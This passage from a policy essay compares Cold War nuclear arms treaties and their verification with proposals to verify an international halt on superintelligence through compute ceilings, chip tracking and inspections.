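His point about scientists applies less strongly to AI. Companies under a halt could still work profitably on systems below the ceiling, so their researchers and data centres would stay busy. An honest country could therefore resume more easily if its rival broke the agreement, but a cheat could also prepare more easily. A company could obey a ban on large training runs while buying chips, collecting data and testing better algorithms on small models, then begin a much larger run than anyone had attempted before the halt. Each of these preparations would have an ordinary commercial explanation, unlike a test range for 100-megaton bombs.

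## What nuclear arms treaties limited and what they left free

The testing pause restricted only an activity. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also limited the weapons themselves, in agreements that generally became stricter and easier to check. None of them covered everything, and both governments tended to put their effort into whatever an agreement did not limit.

| Agreement | Main limits | Left free | How the parties checked |
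|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | American launchers: 1,054 on land, up to 710 on submarines. Soviet launchers: 1,618 on land, up to 950 on submarines. | Warheads per missile, bombers, mobile missiles | National technical means |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, with 100 interceptor launchers per site; one site each after a 1974 protocol | Research; defences against aircraft | National technical means |
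| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, with lower limits on missiles with multiple warheads | Total warheads | National technical means |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles at sea and on aircraft; the warheads themselves | On-site inspection until 2001; national technical means |
| START, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers each, counted as carrying 6,000 warheads | Warheads in storage; short-range nuclear weapons | On-site inspection, shared test data, national technical means |
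| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, with 1,550 warheads | Warheads in storage; short-range nuclear weapons | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges, national technical means |

### A freeze on launchers

SALT I counted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles, because satellites could see them. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both countries from starting new silos after 1 July 1972 and from converting light-missile silos to hold heavy missiles. Each could reach its higher ceiling on submarine launchers only by dismantling older launchers. Both promised not to deliberately hide weapons from the other's satellites and set up a joint commission to handle complaints.

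Under the SALT agreement, the United States gave up very little that it was building. It had no missile silos under construction, and its next class of missile submarine was years away. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes. At that rate it could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years, but the agreement limited it to 62. The notes acknowledge, however, that Moscow might not have intended to build more land-based missiles even without the agreement.

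The negotiators also failed to agree on what counted as a heavy missile. The American delegation announced its own definition on the day of the signing and said it expected Moscow to take it into account. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced and carried up to six warheads instead of one. American critics called this a violation, but Moscow had never accepted the American definition.

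### How warhead totals rose under the freeze

SALT I did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, so a country could replace a single-warhead missile in a silo with one that carried three or more and stay within the limits.

Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987* estimates both sides' total long-range forces, including bombers, at the end of each year.

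| | Launchers, 1972 | Launchers, 1982 | Warheads, 1972 | Warheads, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,049 | 1,644 | 2,139 |
| Soviet land-based missiles | 1,547 | 1,398 | 1,547 | 5,862 |
| All American long-range forces | 2,167 | 1,921 | 7,601 | 10,515 |
| All Soviet long-range forces | 2,207 | 2,545 | 2,573 | 8,904 |

The Soviet Union had fewer land-based missiles in 1982 than in 1972 but almost four times as many warheads on them. Three new types of missile account for most of the growth. At full deployment the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s with up to ten warheads each, 360 SS-19s with up to six and 150 SS-17s with up to four, enough for 5,840 warheads on 818 missiles. Its total number of launchers also rose, because SALT I let it finish the submarines it was building. But if each Soviet missile had carried as many warheads in 1982 as in 1972, the extra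 launchers would have added only about 330 warheads. The actual increase in warheads on missiles was more than 6,300.

Most of the American growth was at sea. The navy had fewer submarine missiles in 1982 than in 1972, but the number of warheads on them more than doubled, from 2,384 to 4,992.

These figures are estimates. The Pentagon's published counts were lower, at 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972 and 9,000 and 7,000 at the start of 1981. Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, explain that the Pentagon counted fewer bombs for each bomber. They also assume that every Soviet missile carried its maximum load, which they consider unlikely. In all the counts, both arsenals grew, and the Soviet arsenal grew much faster.

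Negotiators had a chance to stop this in 1970, when the United States proposed a ban on multiple warheads. But it insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow was bound to refuse. The Soviet counter-proposal would have banned production but allowed tests, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. A ban would have been hard to check because satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, but neither government was trying very hard to get one. McGuire writes that SALT I intentionally left out warheads because the United States was well ahead in them. That lead shrank from about 5,000 warheads to about 1,600 in ten years.

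By the late 1970s many Americans feared that new Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) disputes that this "window of vulnerability" ever existed, but notes that the fear helped to justify the American build-up that followed. The United States had kept limits on multiple-warhead missiles out of SALT I to protect an advantage, and within a decade it was spending heavily to offset the Soviet ones.

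SALT II, signed in 1979, was meant to close the gap. It capped missiles with multiple warheads and froze the number of warheads on existing types. But it allowed each side 820 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, two more than the Soviet Union went on to deploy. The US Senate never voted on the treaty, though both countries said they would respect its limits. In June 1985 the White House announced it would dismantle a missile submarine to stay within them. President Ronald Reagan abandoned the treaty the following year, citing Soviet violations.

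A cap on the computation used to train AI models would have a similar weakness. Inspectors might be able to count the computation, but better algorithms would let developers get more out of each operation. The gap in SALT I mattered less because extra warheads changed little for two countries that could already destroy each other. Under a halt, even slow improvement below the cap might eventually produce the system the cap was meant to prevent.

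### Giving up missile defence

The ABM Treaty is the closest Cold War precedent for renouncing a capability that neither side yet had. In 1972 the Soviet Union had interceptors around Moscow, and the United States was building its first site in North Dakota. Neither could defend its whole territory, and both promised not to try. The treaty allowed each country two sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, one near the capital and one near a field of missile silos. Both also agreed not to develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

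The American argument for the treaty began with the number of Soviet warheads a defence would have to stop. A defence that stopped nine in ten of the warheads on Soviet missiles would have let through about 200 in 1972 and more than 800 in 1982. An attacker could respond to each new interceptor by adding warheads, generally at lower cost, so the defender would spend a great deal and be no safer. A partial defence could also be dangerous in a crisis. It would work best against the few missiles an enemy had left after being attacked, so each government might suspect the other of planning to strike first.

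Soviet leaders did not accept this reasoning at first. In 1967 McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up missile defences. Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and aggression immoral, according to the historian Hal Brands, cited in ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*. Three years later Soviet negotiators were pressing for limits on missile defence, and American technology worried them most, according to James Cameron, a historian of nuclear strategy. They may have come to agree that defence was futile, but they would have wanted the treaty anyway if they expected the American system to be better than theirs.

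The United States gave up less under the treaty than its technical lead in missile defence suggests. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for the American system by a single vote, and Nixon wanted the programme largely as something to trade. After the treaty, the army finished the North Dakota site, then shut it down within months of completing it. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow.

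The treaty also committed the two countries to discuss limits on any new kind of defence based on "other physical principles". After Reagan began a large research programme on space-based defences in 1983, his lawyers argued that this clause allowed him to test such systems. Congress resisted, and the administration kept its tests within the stricter reading of the treaty. The treaty survived until June 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew in order to build defences against smaller nuclear powers such as North Korea. The two rivals had forgone nationwide defences for thirty years, but for much of that time most American experts doubted that such a defence would work.

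### Removing a whole class of missiles

The INF Treaty banned weapons that worked. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 missile against Western Europe in the 1970s, and in 1979 NATO decided to respond with American missiles while offering talks. The American missiles arrived in 1983. One type, the Pershing II, could hit targets in the western Soviet Union about ten minutes after launch.

Under the 1987 treaty, the two countries first exchanged lists of all their missiles and launchers in the banned range, with their locations. Inspectors visited the sites to confirm the lists, then watched crews burn, blow up or crush the missiles. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors could return to the declared sites at short notice for another ten years, up to 15 times a year for the first five years and 10 times a year after that. They also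 kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country.

A complete ban is easier to police than a cap. Under a cap, inspectors who find a missile have to work out whether it exceeds the limit, whereas under the INF Treaty's complete ban, a single SS-20 found anywhere after 1991 would have proved a violation. A few hidden missiles would not have mattered much militarily, since the United States and the Soviet Union had other ways to hit the same targets. The treaty did not limit their long-range forces, which Norris and colleagues estimated at about 13,000 American and 10,400 Soviet warheads in 1987. It also let both countries keep the nuclear warheads they removed from the banned missiles.

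The INF Treaty is therefore the best example of rivals giving up weapons that both had paid for and deployed. Both sides could accept the loss because they kept so many other weapons.

### Cutting the long-range arsenals

START was the first treaty to make large cuts in long-range weapons, and the first in force to limit the warheads on them. Its negotiators assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than that. Moving from counting silos to counting warheads had taken 19 years, largely because counting warheads required inspectors.

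Under the counting rules, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry, so each country could have more than 6,000 weapons and still comply. The Soviet Union also agreed to cut its SS-18s, the missiles American planners feared most, from 308 to 154.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2019) attributes the steep fall in Russia's deployed warheads partly to START and partly to a shortage of money. The timing supports a large role for money, because much of the fall came before START entered into force in December 1994. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) puts the Soviet long-range force at about 11,500 warheads in 1989 and the Russian force at about 8,000 in 1994. However, both sides had been preparing for the treaty since they signed it in 1991.

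The PIR Center's *Strategic Offensive Arms Control* (2021), from a Russian research institute, credits New START with sizeable reductions in US and Russian forces and in both countries' capacity to put warheads back on missiles quickly. The Congressional Research Service calls the reductions modest but values the limit on Russian forces and the information that came with it. The first data exchange, in February 2011, suggests that Russia had little to cut. Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, both already below the treaty's ceilings. The United States declared 1,800 and 882.

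### A radar and a missile

Both sides complained about each other's compliance throughout this period. Some problems were small, as when the Soviet Union admitted in 1976 that it was behind schedule in dismantling old launchers under SALT I. Two violations were much more serious.

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help direct a nationwide missile defence. In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites. In 1987 it let three American congressmen look around the unfinished building, but only in October 1989 did the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, tell the Soviet parliament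 that the radar was a clear violation. The Soviets seem to have chosen the site for convenience, since a legal one on the northern coast would have been much more expensive to build on.

The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the dispute. It told Moscow that it would not sign START while the radar stood, and in September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed unconditionally to tear it down. The United States had leverage because Moscow wanted START, and satellites had spotted the violation years before the radar could have worked.

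The violation that ended the INF Treaty was much easier to hide. American officials believe that Russia began flight-testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. The treaty allowed a country to fire a missile of any range from a fixed test launcher if it intended to deploy the missile at sea or on aircraft. In 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had disguised its tests by firing the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then to less than 500 from a mobile one. Each flight looked legal unless analysts realised that both involved the same missile.

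The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013, accused Russia publicly in 2014 and reported that the missile was in service in early 2017. Russia first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. It later acknowledged the 9M729 but insisted its range was within the limit. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including placing missile defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire banned cruise missiles. After years of failed diplomacy, the United States withdrew in August 2019. Later that month it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

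| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| American detection | 1983, during construction | Tests began in about 2008; Washington raised them in 2013 |
| Status when the dispute ended | Unfinished | In service |
| American response | Stayed in the treaty and withheld START | Negotiated for six years, then withdrew |
| Outcome | The Soviet Union demolished the radar | The treaty ended and Russia kept the missile |

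Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, before tests of the 9M729 missile began. Even if they had continued, inspectors might have missed the missile, because they could visit only declared sites and monitor the gates of one plant, which did not make it. American intelligence eventually detected the missile with national technical means. By then Washington had less leverage than it had had over Krasnoyarsk, because no new treaty was on offer that Moscow wanted enough to scrap the missile.

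Even the slower of these discoveries came sooner than that of the full germ weapons programme, because radars and missiles have to be built or tested in the open. The germ programme ran for well over a decade under the BWC before a defector exposed its scale. The United States had thousands of warheads that the cheating did not affect, so neither violation endangered it much, and an American president could spend six years arguing over a violation without great risk.

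### Testing McGuire's rule

McGuire argues in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that two countries reach a strategic arms control agreement only if they are already at overall parity or one has accepted that it can't win. He applies this rule to each of the treaties, but most of them fit it less neatly than he suggests.

McGuire counts SALT I as a deal between equals because the Soviet advantage in launchers balanced the American advantage in warheads. That is reasonable, but the result depends on the measure. When the United States signed SALT I, it had three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. A British minister told the UK Parliament in April 1983 that the Soviet Union had passed the United States in total destructive power in the late 1960s and in missiles and bombers in the early 1970s, while the United States still had slightly more warheads. Parity in 1972 mainly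 meant that each country could destroy the other whatever happened.

The ABM Treaty put equal limits on both sides although the Americans had better technology. McGuire explains that the Soviet Union was ahead in deployment, and that the United States did not think missile defence could give it an edge. His rule leaves out this second reason for signing, that a country may give up a lead because it has decided the lead is worthless. Advocates of a halt hope that governments will come to see superintelligence this way, though because it would be too dangerous to use rather than too easy to defeat.

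SALT II fits the rule well, since it set identical ceilings at a time of rough equality. START also fits on paper, but the Soviet Union was close to bankruptcy when it signed and collapsed five months later. The treaty also required it to halve its SS-18 force, a cut with no American equivalent. START could equally be grouped with the INF Treaty, as an agreement by a country that had concluded it could not keep up.

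The INF Treaty is McGuire's main example of a country locking in its own disadvantage. Gorbachev wanted to escape the cost of the arms race. But the treaty also favored the Soviet Union in one respect, because it removed American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, while the SS-20s the Soviets gave up could not reach the continental United States. A leader who still hoped to compete might have accepted it too.

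New START is the most interesting precedent for a halt. Its ceilings forced the United States, which led in deployed missiles and bombers, to reduce them, while Russia could have built more. China might accept a similar arrangement on AI, in which the United States waits at a ceiling that both countries may reach. But the United States lost almost nothing under New START, because 1,550 warheads deterred Russia as well as 1,800 had.

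The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the clearest counterexample to McGuire's rule. Norris and colleagues estimate that the United States then had about 3,600 long-range warheads and the Soviet Union 600. Moscow had not given up the race, since it multiplied its arsenal over the next two decades. McGuire classifies the treaty as a deal between equals because both countries had already tested a great deal and accepted the same restrictions, but his rule requires overall strategic parity, not just parity in testing. The treaty did not end the American lead, and McNamara told the Senate that it might even widen that lead because American scientists were better at the underground tests it allowed.

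His stricter claim, that no leader has used a treaty to give up its overall strategic advantage, holds in all of these cases. It is a stronger reason to doubt that a halt is achievable than the rule about parity. The sample is small, but none of these treaties required a government to give up something it still expected to be decisive.

### What else the superpowers wanted

Cameron doubts the assumption behind McGuire's rule, that the treaties were mainly about the balance between the two signatories. If both governments had wanted above all to make a surprise attack less likely, they should have limited multiple warheads early. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each silo it destroys. But a missile with ten warheads can threaten several silos, which makes striking first look more attractive. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found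 the theory of arms control, complained in 1985 that the talks had gone wrong by neglecting such dangers.

*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers were also protecting their joint dominance of world politics. Both feared a West German bomb, and after China's first nuclear test in 1964 both worried about how many other countries would follow. The test ban made it harder for new countries to develop nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed its non-nuclear members to never acquiring them, while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. Some of the superpowers' own allies resented what looked like a partnership to run the world.

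By the late 1960s the two governments were also losing support at home and among their allies. Cameron thinks American domestic politics had the most direct effect on SALT I. The Vietnam War had turned much of Congress against new weapons, so Nixon could not count on outbuilding the Soviet Union. By late 1970 he had also made little progress on Vietnam or China and needed a success, so he sped up the arms talks. He publicly defended the agreements as a way to limit a wasteful and dangerous arms race, but privately shared many of his critics' doubts.

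John Maurer, another historian whose work Cameron draws on, sees the treaties as a form of competition. He argues that Nixon used SALT I to cap the Soviet build-up in launchers and quieten opposition in Congress while shifting the race to technology, where the United States was stronger. The programmes that accompanied the agreement support this reading. Laird made new weapons a condition of the Pentagon's support, and the administration went ahead with work on a new submarine missile, a new land-based missile and the B-1 bomber. The plan worked less well than Maurer's account might suggest, since the Soviet Union soon had thousands of multiple warheads of its own. But warhead counts don't measure the accuracy and reliability of each side's missiles, where American planners expected to stay ahead.

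Cameron's and Maurer's explanations are compatible, because a government can cooperate with its rival to keep third countries weak while still trying to get ahead of that rival. Both explanations make agreement between rivals look more achievable than McGuire does, because neither requires the two sides to trust each other or stop competing. Washington and Beijing might share an interest in keeping superintelligence away from everyone else. But the nuclear powers exempted themselves from the ban they wanted for others, whereas a halt on superintelligence would bind the two leading countries first.

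### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one five-year extension, which the United States and Russia had already used. Perry World House attributes the failure to replace it mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's nuclear build-up. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the central limits while the two governments worked on a new agreement, and that Trump turned him down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China.

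*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded that week, discussed reports of a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six months ran out, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, reported that Washington still wanted a better deal that included China. A source told the newspaper that Washington and Moscow were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

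Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as the talks about AI. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated what Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their statement contained no steps towards limits.

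The obstacle to a three-way treaty is the gap between the arsenals, as McGuire would predict. China has a little over 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A cap at present levels would keep China's arsenal far smaller than the other two, and an equal cap would require enormous American and Russian cuts or allow China to build thousands more warheads. Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. He said a country needs only about ten, but cutting so deeply was "a hard thing" for him to do.

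Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any arms control. That may be a sign of flexibility or simply an omission. Those two countries have no agreed limit on their long-range weapons, and neither has inspected the other's missile bases since the pandemic interrupted visits in March 2020.

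## Whether an AI halt would be easier to check than a germ weapons ban

Inspectors could probably check large AI data centres more easily than anyone could have checked the Soviet germ laboratories. But a halt to superintelligence would also have to cover small groups of chips and research into better algorithms, which are much harder to find. The table compares a missile silo and a germ laboratory with a large and a small AI facility, because outsiders can see much more of the large one.

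| | Missile silo | Germ laboratory | Data centre with 10,000 AI chips | Cluster of 1,000 AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible size** | Clear in satellite images | Can look like any other building | Usually recognisable by its cooling equipment | Can look like an ordinary commercial building |
| **Power use** | Not a useful clue | Not a useful clue | About 10 megawatts | About 1 megawatt |
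| **Scarce inputs** | Long-range missiles | Almost none | Advanced chips from a few factories | The same chips, in smaller numbers |
| **Number of sites** | 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet land-based launchers under SALT I | 40 to 50 Soviet sites, among many more civilian ones | 335 to 1,325 data centres of this size or larger | Fewer than 30,000 of this size or larger |
| **Civilian use** | None | Vaccines, medicines, food | Commercial AI and other computing | Company and university computing |
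| **How fast evidence can vanish** | Slowly, in view of satellites | Within days, if staff clean the tanks | Files at once, chips slowly | Files at once, chips fairly quickly |

Most of these figures for AI come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The site counts include data centres of every kind and probably miss some in China.

The biggest difference between AI and germ weapons is that AI needs scarce equipment. A laboratory can regrow its stock of germs from a single vial, but advanced chips depend on a handful of companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, which would give inspectors more factories to watch.

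Unlike missile silos, data centres are dual use, so inspectors would have to count the chips and find out what they were being used for.

### How MIRI's draft would check a halt

Scher and colleagues would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations (a trillion trillion steps of arithmetic). The Chinese company DeepSeek already used about three times that many to train its V3 model, released in late 2024. Their draft would let people keep using existing models but limit any further training of them to 10^23 operations.

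Developers who wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit their code and data first. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the work in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train a smaller model without permission.

The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 990 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Governments would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. They would register the location, type and number of its chips, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making chips.

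Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and their own observations. They could also rerun some of the operator's declared work to see whether they got the same result. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This would be expensive, but it is already technically possible. Inspectors couldn't resolve their doubts this way at a vaccine plant that people depend on.

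The draft relies mainly on people to check research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations, including former AI laboratories. Governments could also face up to 20 surprise inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to demand inspections, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that none has ever used it.

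### How long a hidden cluster would need

The time a cluster needs to reach the ceiling depends on the number of chips, their speed and how much of that speed the training uses:

time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of full speed)

Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations. Training rarely uses chips so efficiently, and at 40 percent of full speed they would take five years. A thousand H100s at 40 percent would perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the ceiling in 29 days.

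The same calculation gives the times for other clusters and limits, all at 40 percent.

| H100s | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times because they assume that developers use an 8-bit number format, which doubles an H100's speed, and reach 50 percent of full speed. A thousand chips would then take less than 12 days.

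The rule about 16 chips protects the main ceiling fairly well, since few people would spend five years on a single training run. It protects the limit on retraining existing models much less, because a cluster small enough to stay undeclared could reach 10^23 operations in six months.

MIRI's timetable for finding clusters closely follows this arithmetic. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. On MIRI's assumptions, each deadline falls just before the smallest clusters it covers could reach 10^24 operations, which leaves almost no room for delay. The timetable also conflicts with the draft treaty, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips.

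A higher ceiling would be easier to police. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban training only above 10^27 operations, which would take a thousand H100s about 80 years. Inspectors could then ignore clusters that small, but developers could legally train models with a thousand times as much computation as MIRI would allow. MIRI chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

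### How small a cluster inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody was deliberately hiding them. Their evidence includes a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test sample, it found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. MIRI also thinks clusters of 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, but is unsure about clusters of 1,000.

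Sales records can help investigators find smaller clusters. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A cluster of a thousand chips would hold one in every 20,000 worldwide and, at MIRI's 2025 prices, cost about $31 million, which is very little for a government. MIRI also estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the records are least complete in one of the two countries that matter most.

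Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a government were hiding them, although they think the larger cluster would be difficult to conceal. They divide enforcement into finding hidden chips, tracking new ones and controlling known ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on computation is lowered.

The search would at least get easier if inspectors managed to track new chips. A government could then enlarge a secret cluster or replace its worn-out chips only by taking them from a monitored supply. MIRI says AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. A hidden stock would therefore be most dangerous at the start of a halt. Inspectors looking for germ weapons would not have this advantage.

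### What counting chips misses

Chip limits become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. Sixteen chips running at 40 percent of full speed could then train it in about three weeks instead of five years. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

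Counting chips also doesn't show who has a copy of a model. Training produces numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without repeating the training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each. They had released the weights of many of these models, and no inspector could recall all the copies. Companies keep their best models' weights secret, but Scher doubts that their security would stop a determined government from stealing the weights.

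Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one and is harder to check. An inspector might recognise a large training run from the way its chips exchange data, but would have to examine the content of the work to tell whether a model was helping with forbidden research. In August 2025 MIRI did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter much. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when a halt took effect.

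Some research needs only a few people and paper, at least at first. Testing an idea usually takes chips, but often not many. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s are half of what MIRI's draft would let anyone own without declaring it, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters that small.

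Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a secret research group would eventually want more chips. Inspectors would have access to the biggest clusters and could review the training code there for unfamiliar methods, which might come from illegal research. This would make a secret discovery harder to use, unless the group also had a large secret cluster.

Scher considers 28 ways to check a research ban and expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be best at exposing secret projects. Relatively few people can advance the most capable AI, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could watch a good share of them. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort put into it to 1 to 10 percent of today's level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is far from certain, ten years of illegal research would achieve no more than one year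 does now.

These methods become less useful as AI takes over more of the research. A project that replaced most of its scientists with AI systems would have fewer people who could defect, as Pasechnik did from the Soviet germ programme, and fewer for inspectors to interview.

The scope of a research ban is also hard to define. The earlier version of the draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, would restrict research into any approach to AI beyond machine learning, the method behind today's systems. The later version restricts only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to check. This narrower rule would interfere less with harmless work, but inspectors would have to judge where research might lead, much as they would have to judge a biologist's purpose under the BWC.

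### What the nuclear record suggests

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well governments have checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and those banning tests. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures, but weaker ones had several. International inspectors at first concentrated on the sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system.

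The record is slightly worse than that suggests. Baker counts the INF Treaty's verification system among the strongest, but it did not stop Russia from putting the banned 9M729 missile into service. A list of known failures also omits any violations nobody has discovered.

Baker nevertheless thinks that, with enough preparation, governments could make large-scale AI training no harder to check than nuclear weapons were. A rough calculation put the direct cost of inspections no higher than what countries already accept for nuclear sites. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends setting up a limited system for AI early and strengthening it when governments are willing.

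Iraq's secret nuclear programme is the more useful warning for an AI halt. Inspectors there examined real nuclear facilities with the right instruments, but they didn't look where the secret work was being done. Inspectors enforcing a halt could likewise check declared data centres thoroughly and miss undeclared ones.

### How ready the tools are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. One relies on security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, which would either intercept data passing between chips or measure things such as the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

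With little preparation, governments could start using the methods that rely on people, but nobody knows how well they would work against a disciplined and loyal group. Cheats could probably get around the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, though engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

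Their task is also easier than enforcing MIRI's draft would be, because they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At 40 percent of full speed, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about four times as many operations as MIRI would allow. A system that caught every project of the size they consider could therefore still miss a violation of MIRI's ceiling.

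*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The paper assumed that algorithms might improve quickly and that developers could spread training across many small sites. One of its schemes would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate facility that both sides trusted to analyse the results without revealing secrets.

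Building security features into chips could take longer. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that a capable government could not easily defeat. Companies would then have to install the features. MIRI thinks companies could adapt existing chips in another one or two years, while replacing the chips might take four. The total would be three to seven years with adapted chips, or six to nine with new ones. More than a year after the 2024 estimate appeared, MIRI had seen no significant progress.

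Researchers have made some progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. Inspectors would not have to trust the chips, which is an advantage when one country made them and another is using them. But the method only covers data centres that inspectors already know about, and someone would still have to check whether the declared work was legal.

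*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments could begin physical inspections now, although these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Rivals would most want audits meant to catch active deception, but the paper cites a judgment that these audits, the most demanding kind, are not yet feasible.

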